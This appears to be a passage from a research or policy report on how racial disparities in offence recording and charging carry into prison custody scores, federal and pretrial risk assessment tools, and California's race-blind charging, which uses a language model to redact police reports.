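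The analysis may understate the effect of offence severity on custody levels. The department did not supply gravity scores, so the researchers looked them up from abbreviations of each person's offences. When an offence could have several scores, they used the highest. Theft of services, for example, scores from 1 to 3 depending on the amount stolen, but everyone convicted of it received a 3. This gives less serious cases the same score as more serious ones, which weakens any measured link between severity and custody level. The researchers also looked up prior record scores from the listed offences, which may not capture a person's full criminal history.

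This cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of earlier prison commitments came directly from the department's data and had little effect either.

Missing data could also have distorted the result. One model of initial placement used 13,815 complete records, 7,699 of them at level 4. If records were more often incomplete for people with certain offences or custody levels, the link between severity and custody could look weaker or stronger than it was.

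The institutional adjustment score is harder to assess because outsiders do not know how staff calculate it. If staff consider the offence or criminal record, some of severity's effect would appear in the model as an effect of adjustment. But one would still expect people in high custody to have more serious offences on average, and the averages were close.

A small effect per gravity point can also add up. If each point multiplied the odds of high custody by 1.05, a ten-point difference would multiply them by 1.63. The result for race describes the whole difference between Black prisoners and others, so it is not directly comparable with the result for a single gravity point.

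The racial gap suggests that the model is missing something. If PACT does not use race, people with the same inputs should get the same score regardless of race, so a model with all of those inputs, accurately measured, should show almost no separate effect of race. This model showed a large effect, probably because race is correlated with inputs that the researchers lacked or could measure only roughly. Severity may be one of those inputs, but the similar averages make it unlikely to be the main one. The Pennsylvania studies are stronger evidence that a racial gap in custody exists than that severity causes it.

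Severity may also affect custody through overrides. The department labels some offences "problematic", including homicide and nearly all sex offences. Staff used overrides to move 253 people to a higher level at initial classification and 2,797 at the annual review. The "problematic" label was among the four most important factors in the model of annual review overrides. The researchers had less success predicting overrides than custody scores, and they draw no firm conclusions about overrides.

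### Federal points for documented behaviour

The federal scoring rules are public. In the table, a detainer is a notice that another authority has a claim on the prisoner, often because of a pending charge.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Severity of current offence | 0, 1, 3, 5 or 7 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 10 |
| History of violence | 0 to 7 |
| History of escape | 0 to 3 |
| Detainer, by severity of offence | 0 to 7 |
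| Age | 8 if 24 or younger; 4 if 25–35; 2 if 36–54; 0 if 55 or older |
| Education | 0 to 2 |
| Drug or alcohol abuse in past five years | 0 or 1 |
| Voluntary surrender after sentencing | −3 |

Men with up to 11 points normally go to a minimum-security institution, those with 12 to 15 to low security, those with 16 to 23 to medium, and those with 24 or more to high. Women have no medium level and need more points to reach low or high security.

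The Federal Bureau of Prisons tells staff to score the most severe documented behaviour in the current offence "regardless of the conviction offense". In an example from its manual, a person pleaded guilty to simple assault, which is worth 3 points, but the presentence report describes an assault that caused serious injury, so staff assign 7 points.

Suppose two men aged 30 both plead guilty to simple assault. Each has a high-school diploma and scores 4 points for age and 4 for criminal history, and offence severity is the only other item on which they score. The report on one man describes a simple assault, which adds 3 points for a total of 11 and puts him in minimum security. The report on the other describes a serious injury, which adds 7 points for a total of 15 and puts him in low security. The first man normally starts with "out" custody and may work beyond the perimeter, while the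 second starts with "in" custody and may not.

This rule keeps some charging disparities out of the severity score. If prosecutors file harsher charges against Black defendants for the same conduct, the points stay the same as long as the presentence reports describe that conduct the same way. But the rule also means that a prosecutor who reduces a charge because she doubts the police account does not lower the points if that account remains in the report. The judge can still correct the score. In another of the manual's examples, a report attributes two grams of crack cocaine to a defendant, but the judge finds that the amount was less than one gram. Staff must use the judge's finding, which lowers the severity score from 3 to 1.

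Earlier decisions also affect the score through other items. The criminal history item uses the federal guidelines' prior-record points, so longer past sentences can raise it. An unproven pending charge can add up to 7 points as a detainer. Pretrial detention can also matter, because people get a 3-point reduction if the court let them travel to prison on their own some time after sentencing, and courts are unlikely to allow this for someone who has been in jail since arrest.

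Some prisoners must be held at or above a certain security level whatever their points. A man must go to at least low security if his offence has the highest severity rating or he has more than ten years left to serve. If he has more than 20 years left, he must go to at least medium security, and if he has more than 30, to high security. Officials at the Bureau's central designation office can waive these rules and can approve a higher or lower level when they think the score is misleading.

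A prosecutor's choice of charge can affect custody level more through these sentence-length rules than through the severity score. Staff estimate time left by taking 15 per cent off a sentence longer than a year and subtracting any time already spent in jail. Suppose two burglars each had a gun in the car and neither has jail time to subtract. If the prosecutor does not charge one man for the gun and he receives eight years, he has about 6.8 years left. If the prosecutor charges the other man for the gun and this adds five years to the same sentence, he has about 11 years left and cannot go to minimum security without a waiver. Both men would get the same severity score if their reports mention the gun.

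A ten-year mandatory minimum alone would not trigger the rule, because it leaves only 8.5 years to serve. The federal rules show how a charging disparity could affect custody, but measuring how often it does would require data on placements by race.

### California's points for sentence length

California gives much more weight to the length of the sentence. Under the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Operations Manual*, staff add two points for each full year of the sentence, up to 50 points for 25 years or more. They adjust the points if the sentence changes later.

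The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation calculates custody scores using sentence length, including enhancements, which are extra years for circumstances such as using a gun. A four-year sentence adds 8 points, and a five-year enhancement raises that to 18. Disparities in enhancements would therefore directly affect the score.

Almost any racial gap in sentence length would also carry over into California's scores. In the earlier example of defendants who received 60 or 24 months for the same conduct, Black defendants' sentences averaged 9 per cent longer. California would give 10 points for the longer sentence and 4 for the shorter one, so Black defendants would average 7.0 points and white defendants 6.4, also a gap of about 9 per cent. The federal sentence-length rules would not affect any of these people, because even the longer sentence is well under ten years.

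Very small gaps in sentence length may not affect the score because staff ignore extra months. Someone sentenced to five years and 25 days gets the same 10 points as someone sentenced to exactly five years.

Sentence length also limits where some people can be housed. Section 3375.2 of the California Code of Regulations normally requires a person serving life with the possibility of parole to go to a facility at Level II or above. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation says staff can depart from the score in individual cases, for reasons such as safety or a programme need.

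The Utah Department of Corrections assesses the conviction itself. Its *Inmate Classification* policy, revised in June 2026, lists the "Most Serious Felony Conviction" as one item, alongside others such as age and behaviour in prison. In a system like this, a plea to a lesser felony could lower the assessment even if the file describes a more serious offence, whereas the federal severity score would stay the same.

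### PATTERN and early release

Federal prisoners also receive a recidivism score that can affect when they leave prison. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Bureau of Prisons to use a risk and needs assessment system. The bureau's risk tool is the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN). It has separate versions for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. Each version rates people as minimum, low, medium or high risk.

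According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they successfully spend in approved programmes or activities. They earn another 5 days per 30 if both their general and violent scores are minimum or low and their risk has not increased over two consecutive assessments. Over 360 days, the extra credit raises the total from 120 days to 180.

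People convicted of certain offences cannot earn these credits, however low their score. In the review, 57 per cent of the men were legally eligible, compared with 88 per cent of the women.

Many of PATTERN's inputs come from the Bureau's custody assessment, including convictions for violent and sex offences, criminal history points, and past violence and escapes. The tool also counts age, education, disciplinary reports and completed programmes. The National Institute of Justice commissioned two outside researchers for the review, which covered 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. The table lists some of the inputs for men.

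| Share of men | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent conviction | 27.7% | 43.4% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 69.5% |
| Sex-offence conviction | 21.4% | 9.0% | 5.7% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 0 or 1 criminal history points | 33.2% | 12.1% | 35.9% | 51.4% | 21.7% |
| Aged under 30 | 10.4% | 21.0% | 29.9% | 13.1% | 28.5% |

Black men were more likely than white men to have a violent conviction and much less likely to have a short criminal history. But sex-offence convictions were more than twice as common among white men. These figures combine differences in conduct with differences in policing, charging and sentencing, and the review does not separate them.

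The review found that PATTERN predicted reoffending well overall but overestimated risk for some groups. At the same general score, Black, Hispanic and Asian people of both sexes were less likely than white people to return to federal custody or be rearrested. Earlier versions of the tool had the same problem. In April 2022 the Attorney General changed the score ranges for the general risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact, but the overestimates remained.

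Inflated records could explain some of the overestimate for Black men by adding points that do not reflect extra risk. They explain the result for Hispanic men less easily, because Hispanic men had fewer violent convictions and slightly shorter criminal histories than white men. Age may be part of the reason, because PATTERN gives it a heavy weight and Hispanic men were nearly three times as likely as white men to be under 30.

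The pattern among women differs from that among men. Nearly half of Black women had no more than one criminal history point, compared with 38 per cent of white women. Over three years, 27 per cent of Black women returned to custody or were rearrested, compared with 34 per cent of white women.

Risk scores can fall during a sentence. The share of men in the two lower risk levels rose from 40 per cent at their first assessment to 50 per cent at their last. Ageing accounted for about a third of the average drop in men's general scores. Programmes and good behaviour can also lower a score, but the original conviction still counts towards it. Disciplinary reports raise the score, so stricter custody could indirectly delay release if it leads to more reports.

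The general version of PATTERN predicts rearrest or a return to federal custody, and the violent version predicts rearrest for a violent offence. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconviction instead. The National Institute of Justice thinks predicting reconviction might reduce some of the racial differences in prediction, but in August 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready.

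## Why accuracy tests can miss an inherited disparity

Researchers found PATTERN's overestimates by comparing how often people with the same score were rearrested or returned to federal custody. Studies of other risk tools usually check for racial bias in much the same way. This check compares a score based largely on official records with a later official record. If both contain related errors, the comparison may not reveal them.

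### Score gaps and prediction errors

The earlier examples of score gaps follow a simple formula. If *d* is the difference between two groups in how often officials record the same conduct as serious, and *w* is the number of points a tool adds for a serious offence, then

score gap = *w* × *d*

Anyone can read *w* off a published score sheet, but measuring *d* requires knowing what people did.

Most studies test scores for two other things, disparate impact and predictive bias. A tool has a disparate impact if one group receives higher scores or harsher outcomes on average. It has predictive bias if the same score goes with different rates of the recorded outcome in different groups. A tool can have a disparate impact without predictive bias. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, point out that scales are not biased just because women weigh less than men on average.

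The standard test for predictive bias comes from research on educational and employment tests. Researchers try to predict later arrests with four regression models:

1. Race alone.
2. The risk score alone.
3. Race and the score together.
4. Race, the score and an interaction term, which allows the effect of the score to differ by race.

If the third model predicts better than the second, people of different races with the same score have different rearrest rates. If the fourth predicts better than the third, that difference changes as scores rise. A tool passes if neither the third nor the fourth model predicts much better than the one before it.

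### An error the test finds and one it misses

In a hypothetical example, Groups A and B each contain 100 people. In each group, 50 people committed a serious offence, and 40 per cent of them will reoffend. The other 50 committed a minor offence, and 20 per cent of them will reoffend. Officials record every offence in Group A correctly, but in Group B they record ten of the minor offences as serious.

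Group B now has 60 people with a serious offence on file. The 50 correct records include 20 people who will reoffend, and the ten wrong ones include two. So 22 of the 60, or 36.7 per cent, will reoffend, compared with 40 per cent in Group A. The tool gives all these people the same score, so it overstates the risk in Group B. If researchers could observe reoffending directly, they would need about 3,300 people with serious records in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

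Accuracy tests usually use arrests to measure reoffending. Suppose police arrest 50 per cent of the people who reoffend in Group A and 55 per cent in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a serious offence on file | 50 | 60 |
| Their reoffending rate | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Their rearrest rate | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| People with a minor offence on file | 50 | 40 |
| Their reoffending rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
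| Their rearrest rate | 10.0% | 11.0% |

Among people with serious records, the groups' rearrest rates are almost the same, which hides the error. Among people with minor records, police rearrest a slightly higher share of Group B. This difference is misleading because, in a very large study, it might make the tool appear to underestimate Group B's risk.

The two errors could also reinforce each other. If police arrested only 45 per cent of the people who reoffend in Group B, the rearrest rate among those with serious records would be 16.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in Group A. The test would then make the problem with the inputs look larger than it is.

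A large enough study will reveal an error that is only in the inputs. When the outcome label is also wrong, the two errors may cancel or add together, depending on their size and direction. PATTERN's overestimate for Black men could therefore reflect inflated records, a lower chance of arrest among those who reoffend, or both.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call an error in the outcome "label bias". They note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same low-level offences, such as minor drug use. A model trained on those arrests can overstate the risk that Black people will reoffend.

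### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about bias in risk tools began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool used in Broward County, Florida. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, recount that ProPublica found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning the share of people with no new recorded offence whom the tool had rated as risky. Critics replied that people with the same rating had similar rearrest rates regardless of race. Later research proved that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when the groups' overall rearrest rates differ.

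In Broward County, police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that when rearrest rates differ between groups, unequal false positive rates are to be expected and do not show that a tool is unfair.

Neither measure can identify an inherited disparity. In the example above, suppose that a court treats everyone with a serious offence on file as high risk. Among people whom police do not rearrest, 47 per cent of Group A and 57 per cent of Group B are rated high risk. Now suppose instead that every record is correct, that 60 people in Group B really committed a serious offence, and that police rearrest half of the people in each group who reoffend. Group B's false positive rate is still 57 per cent, and people with the same rating still have the same rearrest rate in both groups. Telling the two situations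 apart would require checking the records used as inputs, which the dispute over the outputs did not address.

Equal rearrest rates at each score also don't guarantee that the scores are fair to individuals. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their postcode. If Black and white applicants within each postcode default equally often, the bank's scores are equally accurate for both groups, yet it can turn down creditworthy Black applicants because of where they live. Similarly, an input that counts all robberies alike gives Hale the same points for a robbery involving a shove as another person gets for one involving a gun. Comparing rearrest rates by race would not show whether Hale deserves those points.

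### The federal supervision tool

Skeem and Lowenkamp applied the standard test to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide who needs the most supervision and services. The PCRA has 15 items worth up to 18 points, and half of those points are for criminal history. Lowenkamp had helped develop the tool and worked for the federal courts' administrative office.

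The study began with 48,475 people whom officers had assessed between 2010 and 2013. It matched each Black person with a white person of similar age, the same sex and the same type of offence, which produced a sample of 33,074. The table shows how many of them were later arrested during a follow-up of at least a year.

| PCRA category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
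|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The tool showed little predictive bias. Adding race to the score did not significantly improve predictions of arrest for any offence, and it improved predictions of violent arrest very little. White people were slightly less likely to have a violent arrest than Black people with the same score, so the tool modestly overestimated their risk. It ranked people about equally well in both groups. When comparing a person who had a later violent arrest with one of the same race who did not, the person with the arrest had the higher score 72 per cent of the time among Black people and 75 per cent among white people.

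Black people scored 7.37 on average and white people 6.23. Criminal history accounted for 66 per cent of that 1.14-point gap, and employment and education for 28 per cent. One criminal history item gives a point for a violent offence, and 53 per cent of Black people had that point compared with 38 per cent of white people, so the item added 0.15 points to the gap. Those 0.15 points reflect the whole difference in records, which may include differences in conduct as well as in how officials recorded it. The number of earlier arrests added about twice as much to the gap.

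Matching people by offence type removed any racial disparity in the type of charge behind their current conviction. In the unmatched sample, the racial gap in risk scores was 1.9 points, and criminal history accounted for 73 per cent of it.

Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that the tool is essentially free of predictive bias but could have a disparate impact, depending on how officials use it. They reject the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's claim that criminal history has become a proxy for race. In their data, the correlation with later violent arrests was 0.21 for criminal history and 0.05 for race. These figures are good evidence against the claim that a record predicts arrest only because it reveals race, but they don't show whether officials recorded the same conduct as more serious when the person was Black.

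They also considered the objection that the study had found only "bias predicting bias", with skewed records predicting skewed policing. They rejected it for several reasons, the first being that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both races. But criminal history can also predict arrest equally well when errors in the input and the outcome cancel, as in the example of the two groups.

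Items such as employment and substance abuse improved the predictions even after the model accounted for criminal history, so the tool does more than predict that police will return to people they have arrested before. This result does not establish that the points for criminal history are equally accurate for both races.

Their most persuasive evidence is that similar tools also predict offending reported by the people themselves or by others, which does not depend on an arrest. But a tool could predict these reports well overall and still overestimate one group's risk, so researchers would have to make the comparison separately by race to settle the matter.

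Later research has also mostly found limited predictive bias. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) cites an analysis of 11 studies of six pretrial tools, which found that the tools were, on average, similarly accurate across racial and ethnic groups. But *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) found that most tests for bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. It adds that little research has tried to measure how much bias this creates in the tools.

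### Arrests for violent offences

Skeem and Lowenkamp gave most weight to violent arrests because police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug use or public disorder. They also cite evidence that victims' descriptions of offenders' race match arrest records. For example, about 60 per cent of robbery victims describe the robber as Black, which is close to the Black share of robbery arrests.

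Fogliato and colleagues tested whether police arrest Black and white people equally often for violent crimes. They used police reports of about 3.5 million incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender. The table shows the share that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
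| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Arrests were more common when the offender was white, especially for robbery and assault. Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Police in each area arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis had about half of Tennessee's cases with Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those with white offenders.

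Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. They could not test either explanation with their data. Once they accounted for the details of each crime, the remaining racial differences were mostly small, and their direction depended on which cases they included in the model.

These figures weaken the case that accuracy tests hide an inherited disparity when the outcome is violent arrest. In the example, the error disappeared because police were more likely to arrest people who reoffended in Group B. If police are instead less likely to arrest Black people who commit new violent crimes, the errors would add together, and inflated records should be easier to detect as overestimated risk for Black people. Skeem and Lowenkamp found no such overestimate. If arrests missed a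 larger share of violent crimes by Black people, the PCRA may even have underestimated their risk.

This argument has limits. The incident data omit crimes that nobody reported to police, mostly count Hispanic people as white, and may not reflect the experience of people on federal supervision. Arrest rates per crime also cannot show how often police arrest the wrong person.

Whether an arrest counts as violent also depends on a judgement about severity. Skeem and Lowenkamp's definition includes robbery but not theft, so if Hale shoved another stranger and took another phone, the officer's choice of charge would decide whether he counted as violently reoffending. In the earlier hypothetical county, officers booked 40 per cent of Black arrestees and 25 per cent of white arrestees for robbery after phone thefts. If both groups committed the same number of new phone thefts in the same way, and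 were arrested equally often, Black people would still have 60 per cent more violent arrests.

The same habit could therefore raise both the violent-offence input and the violent-arrest outcome. Fogliato and colleagues cannot rule this out, because their study also relied on police to classify incidents. The risk is probably greatest for robbery and assault, where the facts can be ambiguous, and smallest for murder.

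### Estimating crimes that police did not record

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to compare people with similar offending instead of similar arrest records. They used four tools to calculate risk scores for 10,000 people sampled from court records in Harris County, Texas. They first matched Black and white people by age, sex and arrests, and found only small differences between the two groups' scores.

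They then estimated the crimes missing from the records:

1. They used national surveys to estimate how often offending leads to arrest, by race, sex, age and type of offence. For drug offences and drink-driving, people reported their own behaviour. For violent and property crimes, victims described the offender.
2. They divided the number of arrests in each group by its arrest rate. For example, 100 arrests at a rate of 10 per cent imply 1,000 crimes, while 100 arrests at 5 per cent imply 2,000.
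3. They subtracted the recorded arrests and assigned the remaining crimes at random to people in the same group, giving people with more arrests a greater chance of receiving them.
4. They matched Black and white people again, this time by age, sex and estimated total offending.

The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were than those of matched white people, as a percentage of each tool's range.

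| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.76 | 10.72 |

The gaps grew from 0.5–2.8 percentage points to about 4.5–11. On the PSA's six-point scale for new arrests, the larger gap is about a third of a point. This is because if police arrest one group more often for the same offences, someone in that group will have a longer record than an equally active offender in the other. Matching the two groups by arrests removes that difference before anyone compares the scores.

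Zilka and colleagues think that drug and drink-driving arrests are a likely reason the PSA's new-arrest score had a larger gap than its violence score. In the surveys, Black men were more likely than white men to be arrested for those offences. This fits the view that arrests for minor offences are a less reliable outcome label than arrests for violence.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Harris County's arrest rates may differ from the national ones, and people may not report their offending accurately. There are no data on how unrecorded crimes are distributed among individuals, so the researchers had to assume a distribution. The Black–white gap remained fairly stable under the several assumptions they tried. The gap between Hispanic and white people did not grow in the same way, but the victim survey had too little information on Hispanic offenders for a reliable estimate.

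Some of the increase may also come from the method. When people have nearly identical arrest records, scores based on those records will be close. Adding crimes at random makes the matched people less alike. If Black people in the sample had longer records on average, part of that difference would reappear in the scores even if police arrested both races at the same rate.

Running the simulation with equal arrest rates would have shown how much this matters, but Zilka and colleagues instead tried higher rates for Black people. Doubling the rates raised the gap in the PSA's new-arrest score only from 7.12 to 8.48 points, a small increase compared with the original jump from 1.11 to 7.12. They suggest the increase was small because large differences in arrest rates leave fewer people who can be matched, but this would also be expected if random assignment had produced part of the original jump.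 The study is better evidence that matching on arrests can conceal a gap than of how large the gap is.

### Better at predicting arrests, worse at predicting crime

An accuracy test that uses arrests as its outcome can also give a higher score to a tool that is worse at predicting crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding information can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse.

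Suppose two people each have four arrests in ten years. Police arrest the first for one in five of their offences. The second lives in a less heavily policed area, where police arrest them for one in ten. The first has therefore committed about two offences a year and the second about four. Suppose also that people with records average three offences a year in both areas, and that each person's offending next year falls halfway between their own past rate and that average.

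| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past offences per year | 2 | 4 |
| Expected offences next year | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Expected arrests next year | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The first person will probably commit fewer crimes but be arrested more often. A tool that adds points for living in the heavily policed area will predict arrests better but crime worse, so it will score higher on a test based on arrests.

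Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In many common models, leaving out an input improves predictions of crime if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, that input is associated with more arrests but less offending, or with fewer arrests but more offending. In their simulations, leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions when it had little influence on behaviour. Including it can help if its influence is strong. Arrest data alone cannot show which case applies, because that depends on unobserved offending.

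Few tools use neighbourhood directly, but a variable for offence severity can partly reflect it. In the hypothetical county, one police district booked far more phone thefts as robbery than the other. If police in that district also made more arrests for the same conduct, a robbery on someone's record would predict rearrest partly because it indicated where the person lived. A developer using regression would then give robbery a larger weight, which would widen any score gap caused by uneven recording.

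### The same tool in two states

*Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (Hamilton, 2021) tested the PSA's new-arrest score on 36,298 released defendants in Illinois and 161,330 in Kentucky. This score depends mostly on a defendant's prior record, not the current charge.

| | Illinois, white | Illinois, Black | Kentucky, white | Kentucky, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated low risk | 48.4% | 29.9% | 46.6% | 33.4% |
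| Share rated high risk | 9.1% | 12.5% | 9.9% | 16.2% |
| Rearrest rate, low risk | 8.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Rearrest rate, medium risk | 16.1% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Rearrest rate, high risk | 23.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Rearrest rate, all | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |

In both Illinois and Kentucky, Black defendants were more likely to be rated high risk and less likely to be rated low risk. Hamilton considers this a disparate impact and attributes it to the tool's reliance on criminal history. The tool underestimated Black defendants' chance of rearrest in Illinois, especially in the low-risk band, but slightly overestimated it in Kentucky.

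In Kentucky, Black defendants were about 60 per cent more likely than white defendants to be rated high risk, although their overall rearrest rates were nearly the same. One would expect this if Black defendants' records were somewhat inflated and the outcome label was accurate. In Illinois, Black defendants may have reoffended more than their records suggested, or police may have been more likely to arrest them when they reoffended. A higher chance of arrest could hide inflated records, but rearrest data cannot show whether police treated them differently. Because results differed under the same scoring rules, a finding of bias or fairness in one place may not hold in another.

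These studies compare scores with later arrests. Lawson and colleagues instead reviewed research on whether racial gaps in officials' decisions grow when officials start using a risk tool. They found 21 articles up to July 2023, mostly about pretrial tools. Ten found that the tools neither created nor worsened disparities, eight found that disparities shrank, and three found harsher results for minority groups. Only one of those three was of high quality, but the research as a whole was also of low quality.

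Such results can occur even when the scores contain an inherited disparity, because judges without a tool usually see the same charges and prior records. A judge who would have detained everyone booked for robbery may release some of them after seeing a low score. If officers book Black suspects for robbery more often, the tool's scores would reflect some of that difference, but using the tool could still reduce the racial gap in detention.

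## What happens when the inputs are changed

Reformers can try to reduce the racial disparity that risk scores inherit from official records by reducing the disparity in the records themselves or by changing how a tool counts them. California has taken the first approach, initially by reclassifying some offences and later by hiding race from prosecutors.

### Hiding race from prosecutors

In 2022, California passed a law that makes prosecutors take a first look at most cases without knowing the race of anyone involved. The duty began in January 2025. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026), a proposed ruling on whether the state must pay for the work, describes the procedure:

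1. Staff or software remove the stated race, names and skin colour of suspects, victims and witnesses from the police narrative.
2. A prosecutor who does not know the missing facts reads what is left and decides only whether to charge the case.
3. The prosecutor then reads the full file and chooses the individual charges and any enhancements.
4. If the full file changes the decision on whether to charge, the office records the change and the reason.

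Half of the state's 58 counties use a free program called bc2 for the first step. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), who developed the program, describe how it works in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. The program turns a scanned report into text and uses a large language model to find the narrative. The model then replaces identifying details with labels such as "Victim 3". It must distinguish the name Will from the verb, and a Black suspect from a black car. A final check rejects any version where the model altered too much of the other text.

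Walia and colleagues tested the program on 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions. In 30 per cent of them, an early version missed at least one detail it should have removed, most often a location or a name. After they rewrote the instructions, the figure fell to 6.7 per cent, or 3.3 per cent counting only the three kinds of detail that the law covers. They found and fixed the errors using the same reports, so the program may do somewhat worse on new ones.

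Even a perfectly redacted report can reveal race. Walia and colleagues measured this by having a language model rate the racial clues in 1,445 reports and using the ratings to predict the arrested person's race. The table shows how often such predictions would correctly pick out the non-white arrestee's report from a pair in the same county, one about a white arrestee and one about a non-white arrestee. Guessing would be right half the time.

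| Information available | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| Report redacted as the law requires | 70% |
| Report redacted by bc2 | 63% |
| Only basics such as the county and alleged offence | 53% |

The program does better than the legal minimum because it also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, business names, hairstyles and eye colour. An experienced local prosecutor might be better or worse than the model at guessing race.

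### What the blind review leaves alone

Prosecutors are not allowed to choose individual charges at the blind stage. In Hale's case, a prosecutor would not know his race when deciding whether to charge him, but would know it when choosing between theft and robbery. An office can also exempt some cases from blind review, including homicides, domestic violence, gang crimes and physical confrontations caught on video. If a camera at the bus stop had filmed the shove, Hale's case might not get a blind review.

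This is a serious limitation for offence severity. In the federal cases that Rehavi and Starr studied, prosecutors charged Black and comparable white arrestees about equally often, but filed mandatory-minimum charges more often against the Black arrestees. A review like California's would have hidden race while prosecutors decided whether to charge, but revealed it before they decided which charges to file.

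Police bookings and prior records also pass through unchanged. The software removes a suspect's skin colour, but not an old robbery conviction or an officer's claim that there was a struggle. In *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025), Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, says the cases still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods. Chohlas-Wood, one of the program's designers, agrees that blind charging will not fix disparities in arrests. A pretrial tool may also have scored the booking charge before a prosecutor opens the file.

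More complete blinding could also have a drawback, because it would prevent some prosecutors from using race to correct for uneven policing. Shaffer's estimate for North Carolina implied that more Black people would go to prison if courts treated them like white defendants with similar files.

### Early results and costs

Yolo County's district attorney told Poggio that the county, which began blind charging in 2021, had found no statistically significant racial difference in its charging decisions. Because these cases had already gone through a blind review, the result could mean either that blinding removed bias or that there was little to remove.

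Some evidence from elsewhere supports the second explanation. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black people at about the same rate as similar white people, assuming the data captured every relevant difference. In an experiment, Robertson and colleagues also detected no effect of race on prosecutors' choices.

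A randomised trial of race-blind charging should provide better evidence. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind* describes plans for up to a dozen offices in Missouri, Washington and California to take part. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) registered the trial in *Blind Justice* and planned to measure bias, the overall charging rate and the extra time lawyers spend. The overall rate matters because blinding could lead prosecutors to treat everyone more harshly. Walia and colleagues suggest this may happen if a prosecutor expects most suspects to belong to a disadvantaged group and so pictures every suspect that way. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results.

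The records that California offices must keep may also help. If prosecutors switch from "no charge" to "charge" more often when the full file shows that the suspect is Black, that would be a warning sign of bias but not proof, because the full file can also contain new evidence.

Prosecutors who use bc2 told its developers that blind review adds about 20 per cent to the time they spend on a case. Santa Clara County estimated its costs at $2.0 million in the first fiscal year and $4.3 million in the second, even though the software is free. Sutter County, which is much smaller and bought a commercial product, estimated about $39,000 and $21,000. The local governments seeking repayment estimated the statewide cost at $50 million. When Walia and colleagues surveyed counties in early 2025, five said they were not complying.

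### Counting a different record

A court or developer can change which records are scored instead of altering the records themselves. When Lum and colleagues scored conviction charges in San Francisco, the racial gap in exclusions shrank but the gap in average recommendations did not. They did not test how the change affected the accuracy of predicting rearrest. It probably would reduce accuracy somewhat, since Skog and Lacoe found that a violent booking charge helped predict a new violent arrest.

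Conviction charges in the current case aren't known until after the pretrial decision. Filed charges are available sooner, but using them would reduce the disparity only where prosecutors correct the charges police booked. In San Francisco, prosecutors left the racial gap in booking charges about the same, so a score based on filed charges would have kept most of it.

Dropping offence severity altogether removes its direct effect on the score. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's study of the federal supervision tool, the violent-offence item accounted for 0.15 of the 1.14-point gap in scores between Black and white people. Deleting that item alone would cut the gap by 13 per cent.

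But a developer who deletes an input may also re-estimate the other weights, which can increase the weight on related inputs. The number of earlier arrests contributed about 0.30 points to the same racial gap. If its weight rose by half, it would contribute about 0.45 points, as much as the two items had contributed together, and the gap would be as large as before even though the tool no longer used violent offences.

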